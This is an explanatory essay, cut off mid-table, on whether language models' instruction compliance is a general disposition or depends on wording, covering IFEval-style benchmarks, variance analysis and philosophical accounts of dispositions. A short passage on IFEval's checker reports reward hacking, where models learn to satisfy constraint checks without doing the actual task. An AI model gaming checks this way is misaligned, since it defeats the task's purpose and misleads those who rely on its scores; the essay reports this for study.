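# Is instruction compliance in language models a stable disposition or an effect of phrasing?

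## What is instruction compliance, and how is it measured?

Instruction compliance means that a language model's output does what an instruction asked, regardless of why the model produced it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People instruct them mostly in ordinary prose, for example by asking for a summary in under a hundred words or a reply in French. Models comply most of the time, but how often can depend on how the request is worded.

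Suppose a user asks a short factual question and adds "Answer using exactly eight words", and the model answers in eight words. The user then asks the same question with "Avoid using any number of words other than eight", and the answer is a different length. Both instructions set the same requirement, and a word counter would check it the same way. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs like this one in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* and found markedly lower compliance with the second wording across a panel of models.

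In such a case, the model may have a stable, general tendency to do what people ask (what philosophers call a disposition), and a clumsy sentence got in its way. Or training may have linked certain phrasings to certain outputs, with no general tendency behind the links. Success with a familiar wording is decent evidence about untried wordings if the model has a general tendency, but only about that wording and perhaps very similar ones if it has just learned links. The truth could also be a mixture, and a single pair of answers can't settle which explanation is right.

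### From predicting text to following requests

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text available to the model at each step is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. The model has no other record of the conversation, so a user's instruction can affect the answer only while it, or some trace of it, remains in the context.

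Most systems sample the next token at random, drawing more likely tokens more often, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely token, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Differences between outputs for an identical prompt are called run-to-run variation, and because of them a single failure may be bad luck. Averages vary much less. When Zhan and colleagues ran their plainest wording in two separate collections, compliance was 49.5% and 49.2%, so chance alone would not explain a ten-point gap between wordings in a test of that size.

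Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After this stage alone, a model may well continue a question with more questions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) points out that skill at prediction does not guarantee that a model will follow a user's instruction or work out which task the user has in mind. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses. They hope the model will generalise to instructions, tasks and formats that were absent from the examples, and it often but not always does.

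*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared training on a full set of examples with training on smaller subsets chosen for quality. The subsets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full set did consistently better on a test of instruction following. If compliance were one general habit, a few good examples might be enough to teach it. The full set's advantage suggests that models learn compliance as many separate habits, although the selection may simply have removed the examples with formatting demands.

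Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model generates responses, each response gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward can come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks whether the response meets stated requirements.

In a finished product, the user's message is only part of the context. The system prompt comes before it and contains standing instructions from the developer or operator, such as a rule never to reveal secrets. The context may also include earlier messages and tool output. These sources can conflict, and developers train models to rank them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the usual order, from highest priority to lowest, as system prompt, user, conversation history and tool output.

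An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. The software that carries out its actions is called the harness. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who uses the model Kimi K3 as her personal assistant, through a harness called OpenClaw. The harness adds its own system prompt, determines which tools the model can see, manages the context and retries failed steps. The woman asks the agent to answer her husband's email and move tonight's family dinner. Her preferred time isn't in any of the connected services, so the agent has to ask her. Under a standing instruction, it must also send her husband a short text after replying, asking him to check his email. For an agent, compliance therefore covers actions and their order as well as the form of an answer.

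Long jobs fill the context window. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary so that the work can continue. If the summary leaves out the instruction about the text message, the husband will get one only by chance.

### From a prompt to a score

Measuring compliance requires a clear way to decide whether a model has followed an instruction. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that researchers still use. IFEval tests only constraints, which are individual demands within an instruction that a short program can check. It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard is unclear. The benchmark has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including word counts, forbidden words and fixed closing phrases.

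Google's *Dataset Card for IFEval* shows one full item, in which the model must summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must be at least 300 words long, contain no commas, and highlight at least three titled sections with asterisks. The item also stores a label for each constraint and the settings needed to test it: none for the commas, the number 3 for the highlights, and "at least" and 300 for the length. The checker, a program that applies fixed rules, searches the model's response for commas and counts the highlights and words.

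Suppose the model returns 340 words with three highlighted titles, and its only comma is in the opening line "Sure, here it is:". The response fails the comma test and passes the other two. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that are met, so the response scores two out of three. Prompt-level accuracy credits a prompt only when all its constraints are met, so the response scores zero.

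Those are the strict scores. For the loose scores, the checker tries eight versions of the response, such as one without its first line, one without its last line and one without asterisks, and accepts a constraint if any version satisfies it. Without its opening line, the example response has no commas and passes every constraint. Loose scoring avoids penalising models for harmless additions like this, but it may also pass an answer that exceeds a word limit if removing a line makes it short enough.

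The test doesn't check whether the response is about Raymond III, so 300 words on any other subject would earn full marks if they had the highlights and no commas. This omission does little harm when researchers only want to compare models, but developers also use checkers of this kind as rewards in reinforcement learning. *LIFT* (2026) reports that this leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Its benchmark therefore also scores the main task.

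A checker also cannot determine whether a letter is polite, so researchers ask a language model, called a model judge, to grade demands of that sort. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which the judge answers yes or no to each constraint on a checklist, and the score is the share of yeses. It compares the verdicts of 22 judges with reference labels, which came from human annotators wherever no test script existed. Judges were weakest at spotting violations, which matter most to a study of non-compliance. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.681 on this task, against 0.744 for humans. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both missed violations and false alarms.) For recognising satisfied constraints, the two were almost level, at 0.909 and 0.923.

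Instruction compliance is harder to judge in agents' work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with human labels on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed strongly with the human labels on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had exhausted its resources, but less on instruction following, which requires tracing every action through a long log. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that weaker judges' verdicts were highly sensitive to the prompt they received, which is a problem when using them to study the effects of wording.

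Careful design makes compliance much easier to measure reliably. Yang and colleagues use code to check the final state of their simulated services and judges for the remaining questions, usually taking the majority of three verdicts. In their audits, these majority votes matched human review in 92% to 100% of cases. They also score instructions separately from results, which matters because in the tasks with added behavioural instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts met the outcome requirements but broke an instruction about how to do the work.

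### What a high average leaves open

IFEval scores rose quickly. GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the strict prompt level in November 2023. In December 2025, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.9% for GPT-5, which leaves little room for higher scores.

That figure is an average over hundreds of different requests, each in one fixed wording. Zhou and colleagues recognized that a model might be good only at "a certain phrasing of the instruction", so they rephrased their prompts to vary the language. But varying the language across prompts does not show how a model responds when the wording of a single prompt changes. A model could pass 96% of the prompts and still fail many of them in another natural phrasing. Dong and colleagues found that even GPT-5 scored lower when it had to pass all ten close variants of each item.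 The original prompts have also been public since 2023, so some models may have been trained on them.

A model can also pass a compliance test by coincidence. If a programmer tells an agent to use descriptive variable names and the agent would have done so anyway, the instruction made no difference. To identify such cases, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, ran coding tasks with a rule withheld to see what the agent did by default, and supplemented these observations with their own annotations. They then scored twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 256 rules. Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%. Every model did worse on the rules that went against the defaults, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Most of the compliance remains after this modest drop, but ordinary scores somewhat overstate how well models follow instructions.

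### Why a model fails to comply

A failed check leaves the cause unknown, and the cause matters here because not every failure counts against a general tendency to comply.

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it is unable to, which is different from disobeying. If a model misses an exact word count under every wording and with every kind of help, the most likely explanation is that it cannot count its words reliably while writing. To separate inability from disobedience, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* gives small models instructions that conflict with the usual aim of a familiar task, which makes ignorance of the task a less likely explanation for failure.

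**The model misreads the instruction.** Some apparent misreadings are mismatches between the instruction and the test. For example, a user who wants eight words might be happy with a heading followed by an eight-word answer, but the checker that Zhan and colleagues used counts the heading too. These mismatches are less of a worry where human readers agree on what a wording requires, as they mostly did in that study.

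A model may fail to follow an instruction because compaction has removed it from the context, or because the instruction is still there but has no effect. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) on prompts with one formatting constraint, which they satisfied 86% to 89% of the time. When five arithmetic problems were appended, compliance fell to between 67% and 72%. With the constraint under a prominent heading and a reminder at the end, compliance was between 93% and 100%, so the models evidently had the ability to comply. It is less certain how much the reminder contributed to the recovery, because the new format also dropped the original writing task, which left the models with less to do.

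Sometimes a model states the right decision in its written reasoning and then doesn't follow it. Kariyappa and Suh found a case in which a model's reasoning noted that a secret code must not appear, but its answer included the code. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) sorted failures by stage for nine models facing two competing tasks. In eight of them, the largest share of failures came after the model had correctly identified the tasks and decided which should take priority. For Kimi K3 Max, that share was 95.7%. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, so these shares are better evidence of where the visible process fails than of what inside the model causes the failure.

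**The model gives something else priority**, such as another instruction or a habit from training. Kariyappa and Suh placed a system rule and a conflicting user request in the same conversation. When the two were close together, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures came from ranking them wrongly. With more conversation between them, a growing share came from overlooking or misstating the system rule, so the same model can fail the same test for different reasons. If a system prompt forbids revealing a password, a model that refuses a user's request for it is doing what its developer wanted, but a checker given only the user's request would count the refusal as a failure.

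## What would show that a model is disposed to comply?

A disposition is a standing property that makes a thing respond in a certain way across a range of circumstances. The usual example is fragility, which makes a glass break when someone strikes it. The glass is fragile even while it sits untouched. Philosophers have long argued over what must be true of a glass for it to be fragile, and much of that argument applies to a model that follows an instruction in most wordings but fails to follow it in one.

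A model is disposed to comply if something about it produces compliance in a wide range of circumstances. It need not also want to help or understand the request. A glass can be disposed to break without wanting to, and Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, notes that even the spin, charge and mass of particles appear to be dispositional.

### The simple analysis and its exceptions

Under the simple conditional analysis, x is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if x would give R if S happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis. It is appealing because anyone can check the conditional by striking a glass to see whether it breaks, or by sending a model an instruction to see whether it complies.

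The analysis gives awkward results for a model that complies with most wordings of a request. If S is "someone asks for exactly eight words", then one failure on "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" makes the sentence false, and the model has no disposition to comply at all. If S is one exact wording, the model has a separate disposition for each wording it complies with, and the analysis doesn't settle whether anything unites them.

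The analysis fails for ordinary objects too. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device attached to a live wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The device detects the touch and instantly makes the wire dead, so the wire is live until it is touched but would not conduct if a conductor touched it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and stands ready to change its structure the instant anyone strikes it. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink when it removes a disposition, or supplies a missing one, just as the stimulus arrives.

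A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition, as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, calls this an "antidote" and gives the example of an irascible man who hides his temper by biting his tongue. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. In a story that Lewis retells, a man who hates styrofoam tears apart a styrofoam dish when he hears someone strike it. The dish would end up broken if struck, but not because it was fragile.

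Finks are rare in language models because a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, normally stay fixed while it answers. An instruction therefore cannot remove whatever in the weights underlies compliance. Something close to a fink occurs when a product's software sends certain requests to a weaker model. Mimics are common. One example is the agent that would have used descriptive variable names even without the instruction.

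Masks matter most here. A mask stops a disposition from showing without removing it, so a model can fail to comply and still be disposed to comply. The arithmetic problems that lowered compliance in Mittal's test look like a mask, since compliance recovered under a more prominent format.

Clumsy wording is a weaker excuse for a model's failure to comply than added arithmetic problems are. Researchers can remove the arithmetic problems and leave the instruction intact, but they can't remove the wording, because the wording is the instruction. A bad wording is therefore more like one of the many ways to drop a glass than like the packing that protects it.

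### Whose disposition is it?

Lewis repaired the simple analysis by appealing to the object's intrinsic properties. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that, together with being struck, would cause it to break, provided the glass kept that property long enough. The sorcerer's glass has such a property, since it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line.

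David Lewis restricts his analysis of dispositions to intrinsic properties because of cases like Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the disposition responsible belongs to the brother. Similarly, compliance can come from the harness around a model. If a harness counts the words in every answer and sends those that miss the limit back to the model, users will see excellent compliance with word limits, but the model itself may contribute little to it.

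Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, distinguish a uranium pile, which is disposed to melt down, from the system made up of the pile, its moderating rods and a working fail-safe mechanism, which is not. A claim about compliance likewise has to specify whether it concerns a model, a model with a particular system prompt, or a whole agent.

Handfield and Bird also argue that a thing lacks a disposition if something permanently built into it stops that disposition from showing. If the sorcerer builds his protection permanently into the glass, the glass isn't fragile. By the same reasoning, a model whose weights make it fail whenever a request takes a certain form has a narrower disposition to comply, rather than a general one hidden by some inner obstacle. They allow that temporary states may be an exception, since a drunk person who cannot add today may still be disposed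 to add correctly.

Some philosophers keep the simple analysis and add the exceptions to the description of the stimulus. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not when struck with it. Bird objects that nobody could list every possible antidote. A catch-all phrase such as "under standard conditions" avoids the list, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known worry that the claim may then mean only "it would break unless it didn't". Likewise, "the model follows clearly worded instructions" is empty if the only test of a clear wording is that the model follows it. The claim needs an independent standard of clarity, such as whether human readers agree on what the wording requires.

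### Dispositions that come in degrees

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replace the single "if" sentence with a claim about many cases. They hold that an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. Each case is one specific way for the stimulus to occur, such as a drop from one metre onto a surface of a given hardness.

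Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, sets out the examples behind this proposal. A sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel would shatter if it landed on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force, but it isn't fragile. A crystal glass that would survive one particular kind of drop and no other is still fragile. The account classifies both correctly. It also explains comparisons, since it counts one glass as more fragile than another if it would break in more cases.

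On this view, a model that complies with most wordings is disposed to comply to a degree, and a single odd failure does not cancel the disposition. The required proportion of cases depends on the disposition and the setting. Vetter mentions a man disposed to become violent in the evening, who might do so on only a third of evenings, and suggests that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of drops. A 70% compliance rate might be plenty for a tool that suggests party games but far too low for an agent told not to delete files.

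It is difficult to measure a disposition by the proportion of cases in which it appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many cases and no agreed way to compare proportions of them. There are likewise endless ways to ask for an eight-word answer in English, and a researcher who chose strange ones could make almost any model look unreliable. A compliance percentage is therefore meaningful only for a stated population of wordings, such as those that real users send.

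A deeper problem is deciding which of two models is more disposed to comply when they fail in different ways. Given five wordings of one requirement, Model A complies 80% of the time on each wording, while Model B always complies on four and never on the fifth.

Suppose we treat each wording as a case and count it only if the model would definitely comply. B then scores four out of five, and A scores zero because it might fail on any of them. Vetter rejects this method because it would also give zero to an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of drop, and such an object is surely fragile. She prefers to count complete episodes, including their chance outcomes, which gives A and B 80% each. If we instead count every wording with which the model would probably comply, A scores five and B scores four. The ranking changes with the counting method because a single proportion cannot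 show both how often a model fails and what its failures depend on.

### The same argument about people

Psychologists had met this problem in studying personality. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) examined how well personality traits predict what people do, and how well behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another. The correlations rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40, and even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variance (0.40 squared). Mischel concluded that the idea of traits as broad dispositions was untenable, with the possible exception of intelligence. His case is strongest for predicting a single act. Knowing that a colleague is "conscientious" doesn't help much in guessing whether she will finish a particular report by Friday.

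Seymour Epstein replied that a single act, like a single exam question, is a poor measurement. Luck and the quirks of the occasion largely cancel out in an average over many occasions. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, if behaviour on single occasions correlates at 0.30, two averages of 20 occasions each will correlate at about 0.90. *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system* found a similar pattern in ratings of parents and teenagers talking to each other. A rating of warmth from one situation generalised to other situations with a reliability of 0.58, and the average over all situations and raters reached 0.98. For dominance, a rating from one situation already had a reliability of 0.93.

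Another good reply from defenders of traits was that situations predict behaviour no better. David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of well-known experiments, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, into correlations, and these were also around 0.30 to 0.40.

A stable average rate of honest behaviour is not enough to make someone honest in the ordinary sense, because an honest person is supposed to stay honest when a lie would be easy and useful. The philosopher John Doris took the situationist side in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that the evidence favours local traits, such as honesty in exams, which may not extend to other settings. This is close to the view that a model learns to comply with particular phrasings.

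William Fleeson treated a trait as a distribution of behaviour with a stable centre and a wide spread. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies in which Fleeson and Gallagher repeatedly asked people how they had behaved in the previous half hour. They varied more from one moment to the next than they differed from each other, yet their trait scores predicted their typical behaviour. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* reports a six-day study of more than 900 people. Differences between people made up 16% of the variance in extraverted behaviour and 26% for agreeableness and neuroticism. The rest was variation within individuals.

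Like Epstein's evidence, a language model's benchmark average is repeatable and predicts the next average well. But Doris's objection fully applies to it, because models A and B would have the same average no matter how many times we measured it.

Mischel himself later argued, with Yuichi Shoda, that people's inconsistencies form stable patterns. A child might be reliably friendly with other children but hostile to adults who give warnings. Model B has a similar pattern. It complies with only a narrow range of wordings, but anyone who knows the wording can predict its behaviour perfectly. Compliance can therefore be stable and still depend on phrasing.

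### Splitting the variance

Researchers can put a language model in exactly the same situation a thousand times and then change one word, which psychologists can't do with people. This makes it possible to estimate p = P(comply | content, wording, context), the probability that a model complies given what the instruction demands, how it is phrased and what else is in the context. "Answer in eight words" and "Answer in French" differ in content, while "Answer in eight words" and "Use eight words in your answer" differ only in wording. Even when content, wording and context are fixed, compliance varies from run to run.

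To see how much each source matters, score every output 1 for compliance and 0 for failure. The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean. With only zeros and ones, it depends on the average alone: a model that complies 80% of the time has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, whatever the pattern of its failures. The useful information comes from dividing that total in two:

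total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The term p(1 − p) is the variance between repeated runs of the same prompt. The variance of p comes from differences in content, wording and context.

In the example, only the wording changes. Model A has p = 0.8 for every wording, so wording contributes nothing and repetition accounts for the whole variance of 0.16. Model B has p = 1 for four wordings and p = 0 for the fifth. Repetition contributes nothing to B's variance, because B's response to each wording is certain. The squared distance of p from its average of 0.8 is 0.04 for each of the first four wordings and 0.64 for the fifth. These five numbers average 0.16, so wording accounts for all of B's variance.

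Real models are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes, like model C in the table.

| Model | Compliance on wordings 1 to 4 | Compliance on wording 5 | Average | Variance from repetition | Variance from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% each | 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 |
| B | 100% each | 0% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 95% each | 20% | 80% | 0.07 | 0.09 |

If a program can check the output, running model A up to three times will produce a compliant answer 99.2% of the time. Rerunning model B on the wording it fails never helps, but rewording the request fixes the problem completely. A's failures are spread across all users, while B fails every time for a user who sticks to the fifth wording.

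Measuring the split takes many runs. With one run per wording, A would fail on one wording out of five on average, and a reader could mistake it for B. Ten runs per wording are too few to measure the wording gap reliably, which is the difference in compliance between the best and the worst wording. Chance alone would give A an average gap of about 28 points across the five wordings, although its true gap is zero. A researcher has to subtract the variation expected from chance or collect many more runs.

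Scores that require a model to pass every variant of an item have a similar weakness. Model B can never pass all five wordings, but chance failures alone would limit Model A to passing all five only 33% of the time. Some of GPT-5's drop on Dong and colleagues' ten variants could in principle have come from repeated testing rather than from the changes in wording.

To vary content and context as well as wording, a researcher might take ten requirements, phrase each one with the same five templates, place each version in four contexts and run every combination 50 times, for 10,000 outputs. Averaging p over requirements and contexts gives one figure per template, and the variance of those figures is the share of variance due to wording alone. The same steps give the shares for content and context.

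Some variance will remain because the factors interact. If an "avoid" template lowers compliance by 30 points for word limits and raises it by 30 points for banned topics, its average effect is zero, even though wording matters a lot for both requirements. Reporting the effect of wording within each requirement, as well as overall, is therefore safer. The shares of variance also depend on what the grid includes. Adding garbled sentences, for example, will make wording appear more important for nearly every model.

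### What the two explanations predict

If wording accounts for only a small share of the variation in compliance on one test, that supports a general disposition but does not establish it. A general tendency to comply and a collection of learned links between phrasings and outputs lead to different predictions on five points.

| Test | If the model has a general disposition | If the model has learned separate links |
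|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Compliance is about the same in every wording that people readily understand | Compliance drops on wordings unlike those in training |
| New kinds of instruction | Training on some kinds improves compliance with kinds left out | Improvement stays close to the kinds in training |
| Length | Compliance holds for as long as the instruction remains in the context | Compliance fades as the context grows less like the training examples |
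| Competing pulls | Compliance holds when habit or nearby text favours another response | The more strongly trained response wins |
| Cause | One internal process supports compliance with many instructions | Different processes support different instructions |

Stability under paraphrase is the easiest of these signs to fake. A developer could train a model on thousands of rewordings, and the model might learn enough separate associations between wordings and responses to handle almost anything a tester would try. Transfer to new kinds of instruction is stronger evidence because the training examples did not cover them. But it is hard to establish for commercial models, whose developers seldom publish everything used in training.

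When a model stops following an instruction during a long session, the failure is ambiguous. If the harness has dropped the instruction from the context, the failure is not evidence about the disposition. If the instruction is still there, the intervening text may be masking the disposition, like Mittal's arithmetic problems. If the model quickly complies again after a reminder, that suggests the disposition survived. But a model that needs a reminder every few minutes is not disposed to comply without one, and some jobs depend on that disposition.

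Compliance tests are more informative when something pulls the model away from the instruction, because models with weak and strong dispositions to comply may both follow an easy one. Huang and colleagues found a modest drop in compliance on rules that went against agents' defaults. That drop is better evidence than the overall scores, and its small size favours a general disposition, at least for the coding rules they tested. The competing pull should come from something without authority, such as habit, because giving way to a higher-ranking instruction is itself compliance.

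The prediction about causes is the most contentious, since a disposition doesn't strictly need a single cause. Lewis points out that different things can be fragile because of different properties. He also describes the view of Prior, Pargetter and Jackson that fragility is the property of having some suitable basis or other. On that view, a model with fifty separate mechanisms that together covered every wording would be disposed to comply. The number of causes still matters for prediction, because there is good reason to expect a single mechanism that produced compliance with fifty wordings to work on the next one, and much less reason to expect compliance if each wording needed its own mechanism.

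Evidence about causes has to come partly from inside the model, but a researcher who finds a component that tracks instructions still has to show that it controls what the whole model does. Handfield and Bird discuss a similar problem with a pocket calculator whose processor can add numbers of any length but whose display holds only ten digits. The problem is whether the calculator is disposed to add correctly or only to add short numbers. They argue that anyone who treats the processor as the part that counts has to justify that choice.

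### Why no set of tests can settle it alone

A model's record of compliance fits more than one rule, however many wordings have been tested. Handfield and Bird explain the problem with an example adapted from Saul Kripke. Don uses "plus" for ordinary addition. Van uses it for "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. They give the same answers until someone asks for a sum that includes a number of 57 or more, such as 68 plus 57. Don then says 125, and Van says 5. Similarly, a model that has complied with every wording so far may be following the rule "comply", or the rule "comply unless the request has some feature that nobody has tested".

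The problem also makes mistakes hard to interpret. Someone who adds 189 and 277 and gets 456 instead of 466 may have forgotten to carry, or may be following an odd rule correctly. Similarly, a model that returns nine words when asked for eight might have miscounted, or it might treat every number as approximate. More data can make one explanation much more likely. Answer lengths that cluster tightly around the requested number suggest that the instruction has an effect but the model counts poorly, while lengths unrelated to it suggest that the instruction has no effect.

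Random sampling narrows the gap between finite evidence and general claims, which exists in all experimental science. If a researcher draws 300 wordings at random from real users' requests and a model passes all of them on one run each, the failure rate for requests from that source is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that source. If the 300 requests came from programmers writing in English, the result provides little evidence about how the model would respond to a nurse writing in Portuguese, or to someone deliberately searching for a wording that fails.

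## How much does compliance change when an instruction is reworded?

In 2024 Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that formatting alone can shift a model's accuracy by many percentage points. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between rewordings of the same task and called for tests that use many prompts. Both groups measured correctness, and later researchers tested whether compliance varies in the same way.

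### Ten versions of every prompt

The ten variants on which GPT-5 scored lower come from the IFEval++ benchmark. Dong and colleagues built it by having a language model write nine new versions of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the request, three add a harmless demand that the checker ignores, and three change the constraint or the task. The original prompt and its nine new versions are called cousin prompts.

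One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to get a good night's sleep. The first variant asks for a blog-style article of the same length. The second adds that the post should be plain text with a blank line between paragraphs, and the third changes the length to around 450 words. Only the first is strictly a paraphrase, because the other two change the requirements.

A model gets credit for a case only if it passes every version:

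reliable@k = 1 if pass(y₁) + pass(y₂) + … + pass(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise

Here k is the number of versions, y₁ to yₖ are the model's outputs, and pass(y) is 1 if an output meets every constraint in its prompt. The benchmark score is the average over all 541 cases. When k is 1, the score is the ordinary prompt-level accuracy on IFEval.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, the newest from September 2025. GPT-5 had the highest score on all ten versions, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest among models with downloadable weights.

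| Prompts that must all pass | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 95.9% | 92.1% |
| The original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| The original and three with a changed constraint or task | 88.7% | 80.6% |
| The original and three with an extra demand | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 71.0% |

Rephrasing lowered scores the least. Llama lost about 3 points from rephrasing, and about 12 each from the extra demands and the changed constraints. Much of the reported drop therefore comes from asking for slightly different or more complicated things, which is a fair test of reliability but doesn't measure the effect of wording.

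Weaker models fell further. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, dropped from 58.0% on the original prompts to 22.2% on all ten. The rankings also changed. Gemma 3 27B was 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on the full sets.

The effect of rewording depended heavily on the kind of constraint. Across six of the stronger models, compliance with a request for a title in double angle brackets fell from 99.1% on single prompts to 96.0% when all ten versions of a prompt had to pass. For a request to write everything in capital letters, it fell from 79.7% to 38.7%. Even GPT-5 passed all ten versions in only 44% of the capital-letter cases.

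A language model wrote the variants, so some could be faulty. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to screen them, and in a trial it caught 898 of 900 prompts with planted errors. They also repaired some of IFEval's own prompts, including one that asked for the letter o at least six times when the checker required fewer than six. GPT-5 passed all ten versions in 78.4% of cases, so at most 21.6% of cases can still contain a version that is impossible to pass.

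### How much of the fall is chance?

As with Model A, chance failures alone would lower GPT-5's score on whole sets of prompts. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all four prompts in a set 85% of the time (0.959⁴) and all ten 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). Its actual scores were higher, at 90.4% on the four-prompt sets with rephrasings and 78.4% on all ten.

The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same pass rate, which is surely false because some cases are harder than others and failures cluster on the hard ones. If pass rates were equal, we would expect about 34 of 100 cases to include at least one failure. GPT-5 failed at least once in about 22. The number would have been four if it had failed every version of four cases and passed all the others.

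A model whose chance of passing depends only on the case, not the version, could score anywhere from about 66% to 95.9% on all ten versions. GPT-5's 78.4% is within that range, so its drop from 95.9% does not by itself prove that it is sensitive to wording.

Repeating the same prompt is a better test. Dong and colleagues sampled four open models ten times on each original prompt, at a temperature of 1, and gave credit only when all ten outputs passed.

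| Model | One prompt, once | Same prompt, ten times | Ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Repetition alone produced roughly a third of the fall for Llama and more than half of it for the three Qwen models. Changing the prompt accounted for a further 12 to 18 points. This further drop is too large to dismiss, but it includes the effect of versions that added demands or changed constraints.

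There is little evidence that rephrasing alone causes extra failures. Llama passed the original and all three rephrasings in 88.9% of cases, and all ten repeats of the original in 85.6%. Its score on four repeats would be at least as high as on ten, which puts it between 85.6% and about 92%. The score with rephrasings falls in that range, so on these figures Llama may be no more likely to fail when someone rewords a request than when someone repeats it.

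The comparison is imperfect because the scores for cousin prompts come from greedy decoding, while the repeats were sampled at a temperature of 1, which may exaggerate the role of chance. However, a borderline prompt that always passes under greedy decoding can start to fail after a trivial edit. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many cases fail. The edit probably changed the results by chance, not because the model understands 600 better than 610.

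Other results support this reading. When Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B three attempts at each prompt and counted any success as a pass, the model overtook Llama's 71.0% on all ten versions. It had evidently been able to follow many of the wordings it failed. Those failures looked like Model A's, since rerunning the prompt fixed them. The gains from further attempts shrank and levelled off at about twelve. Prompts that still fail after twelve attempts are more like Model B's fifth wording.

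If models complied through learned links to familiar phrasings, they should do better on prompts that resemble their training text. Dong and colleagues tested whether perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, predicts failure to comply. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, perplexity scored 0.497 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models' stated confidence that they would comply was no better a predictor. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the learned-links explanation, because perplexity covers the whole prompt, and an unusual topic can raise it as much as unusual wording of the constraint.

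### Changing only the wording

A cleaner test keeps the task, the target and the checker the same and changes only the sentence that states the constraint. Zhan and colleagues built one, called WISE, from 100 short questions, such as which planet is the largest. Each question has a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and the checker counts every word in the answer. They ran thirteen models from seven providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each question in each wording.

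The main averages cover eleven of the models. The researchers left out the two Gemini models, whose answers were about three words long whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how the test software saved them. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so its scores may understate what it can do in normal use.

The table gives the share of answers with exactly the right number of words. The researchers collected the data in two rounds and used two of the wordings in both.

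| Wording of the constraint | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
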